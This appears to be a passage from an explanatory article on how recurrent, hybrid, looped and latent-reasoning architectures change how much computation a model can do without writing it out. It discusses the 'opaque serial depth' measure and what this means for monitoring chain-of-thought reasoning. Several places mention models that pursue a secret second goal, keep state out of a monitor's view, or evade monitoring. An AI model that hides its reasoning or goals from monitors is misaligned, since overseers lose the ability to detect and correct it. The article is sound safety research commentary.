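Even with the wider ranges, the update remains linear in the state, so a computer can still merge successive updates. Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* that, for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens, a linear recurrent model needs at most about three times the sequential depth of a transformer. An older nonlinear network would probably need 16 to 20 times the transformer's depth.

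In experiments with artificial tasks, delta-rule models and nonlinear networks learned to multiply a long series of matrices, but transformers and Mamba did not. Only the nonlinear networks did well on a harder task, deciding whether a path connects two points in a graph.

So the delta rule mainly helps a model keep track of things. An agent that moved money among five accounts might be able to track where the money was without writing anything down, which would leave a monitor with less to read. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits can't solve a standard mathematical version of planning. Delta-rule models can be computed by circuits nearly as shallow as those for transformers, so the same limit should apply to them. The limit is on problems of unlimited size, though, and a large model of either kind might still work out a short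 plan within its layers.

### A proof that hybrids can write less

A hybrid can combine the recurrent layers' ability to track changes with attention's ability to look things up. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, May 2026) proves that, for one task, this combination removes the need for a scratchpad (any text the model writes before its answer).

The model reads a string of zeros and ones, followed by a position in the string. It must answer "yes" if exactly one of these is true: the bit at that position is 1, or the total number of ones is odd. For the string 1011 and position 2, the bit is 0 and the number of ones is three, so the answer is "yes". A more practical task with the same structure is listing every event in a server log that occurred while a particular user was logged in. The model has to keep track of the user's logins and logouts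 as well as look up the events.

| Type of model | Scratchpad needed |
|---|---|
| Hybrid with one Gated DeltaNet layer and two attention layers | None |
| Attention only, with a fixed number of layers | Grows at least as fast as some power of the prompt's length |
| Gated DeltaNet only, with a state that is small relative to the prompt | No scratchpad is long enough |

The attention-only model needs to write out its reasoning because it can't compute parity in one pass. The Gated DeltaNet model hits a storage limit similar to the one Jelassi and colleagues proved for copying, and writing afterwards can't recover bits its state has lost.

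Steifer used a version of Gated DeltaNet modelled on Qwen's, with β no higher than 1. A single update can't reverse a sign under this limit, so the prompt contains each bit twice, and two updates together change the stored parity.

The theorem doesn't specify which power of the length is required, so the contrast with "none" is less dramatic than it may sound. For a prompt of a million tokens, the square root would be 1,000 tokens of scratchpad, but the fourth root would be only about 32. The proof also assumes that the model stores its numbers at a fixed precision. Under other assumptions, as Steifer notes, researchers have built transformers that compute parity without writing anything.

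The proof builds the hybrid by choosing its weights, so it doesn't show that ordinary training would find them. Merrill and colleagues' results with small models suggest that training can find solutions to some related tasks. Those results don't show whether a full-sized language model would learn such solutions from ordinary text, but Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid would be a good pair for testing this. The Olmo Hybrid paper proves a similar advantage for hybrids, although its proof relies on an unproven conjecture about what attention can't do.

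A researcher could give both Olmo models tasks that combine tracking with lookup, and limit their reasoning to 0, 10, 100 or 1,000 tokens. The prompts should be short, since reasoning training can damage a hybrid's long-range recall. If the hybrid matched the transformer's accuracy with a lower limit, it would need less written reasoning. To test whether this affects safety, the researcher would then give both models tasks with a secret second goal and compare how often the same monitor detected that goal.

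### Measuring how much a model can compute unwritten

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can carry out between points that people can read, such as written tokens. Each operation takes at most two inputs. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because the numbers can be added in four pairs, then the four results in two pairs, then the last two results together.

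For Gemma 3 27B, a transformer, they calculated an upper limit of 11,662, of which only 340 depends on the length of the text. They also give a general limit for recurrent networks, which grows in direct proportion to the number of tokens because it allows for nonlinear updates, which can't be merged. Without that qualification, the limit would make recurrence look alarming.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, took merging into account. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and use a slightly different definition, so their figures aren't comparable with those for Gemma above. For a standard transformer, they give the approximation

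depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d is the length of the residual vector, and S is the number of tokens. Each logarithm is rounded up. A model with 60 layers and vectors of 8,192 entries has a depth of 4,740 at about a thousand tokens and 5,340 at about a million, so a thousandfold increase in the text adds only 13% to the depth.

They conclude that Mamba and delta-rule models are moderately deeper than comparable transformers. Delta-rule layers add more depth than Mamba layers because their updates are harder to merge. Merging two Mamba updates takes a few multiplications and additions of single numbers, while merging two delta-rule updates requires multiplying matrices. With a state of 128 rows, each entry of the resulting matrix is a sum of 128 products, which takes about eight steps to compute. A million tokens would need twenty rounds of merging, or roughly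 160 steps.

Sheffield and colleagues single out Kimi K3, which has much more depth per layer than standard transformers, and call this "somewhat concerning". They would probably be more worried if K3 got the same depth from stacking ordinary layers. This seems reasonable, because much of K3's extra depth comes from combining linear updates, and a stack of ordinary layers could perform more varied computations at each step.

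A high score doesn't always mean that a model can hide more reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has no recurrent layers, but it also scores high because every layer repeats a normalisation step many times, which adds about 12,200 to its depth. Each normalisation works on only 16 numbers and has no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning of its own. The researchers consider this a flaw in their measure.

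Looped and latent-reasoning models could increase unwritten depth far more. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it writes each token, so four loops make its unwritten computation four times as deep. Latent-reasoning models such as Meta's COCONUT feed their final vector back into the first layer instead of writing a token, so a thousand such steps make the computation a thousand times as deep. By contrast, Sheffield and colleagues estimate that ordinary scaling would take three to four years to double the unwritten depth of transformers. The increase also depends on whether people can read what passes between steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole passage and revises it repeatedly, passing vectors as well as text from one revision to the next. It puts the model's depth at up to 28.6 times that of the matching Gemma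 4 transformer if those vectors are unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they are readable.

### What else affects monitoring

A model with low opaque depth can still be hard to monitor. Sheffield and colleagues designed their measure so that developers could calculate it before training, so it doesn't reflect most of what training does to the text a model writes. If reinforcement learning turned a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the model's opaque depth would stay the same.

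The chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer, while OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that the depth of its computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could be a significant part of the explanation for the decline in monitorability, but they say the cause is unclear.

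Training can also make monitoring easier. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative chains of thought improved monitoring in several settings, including for models that had become harder to monitor. The gains might not survive further training or deliberate attempts to evade monitoring, particularly as models get better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning.
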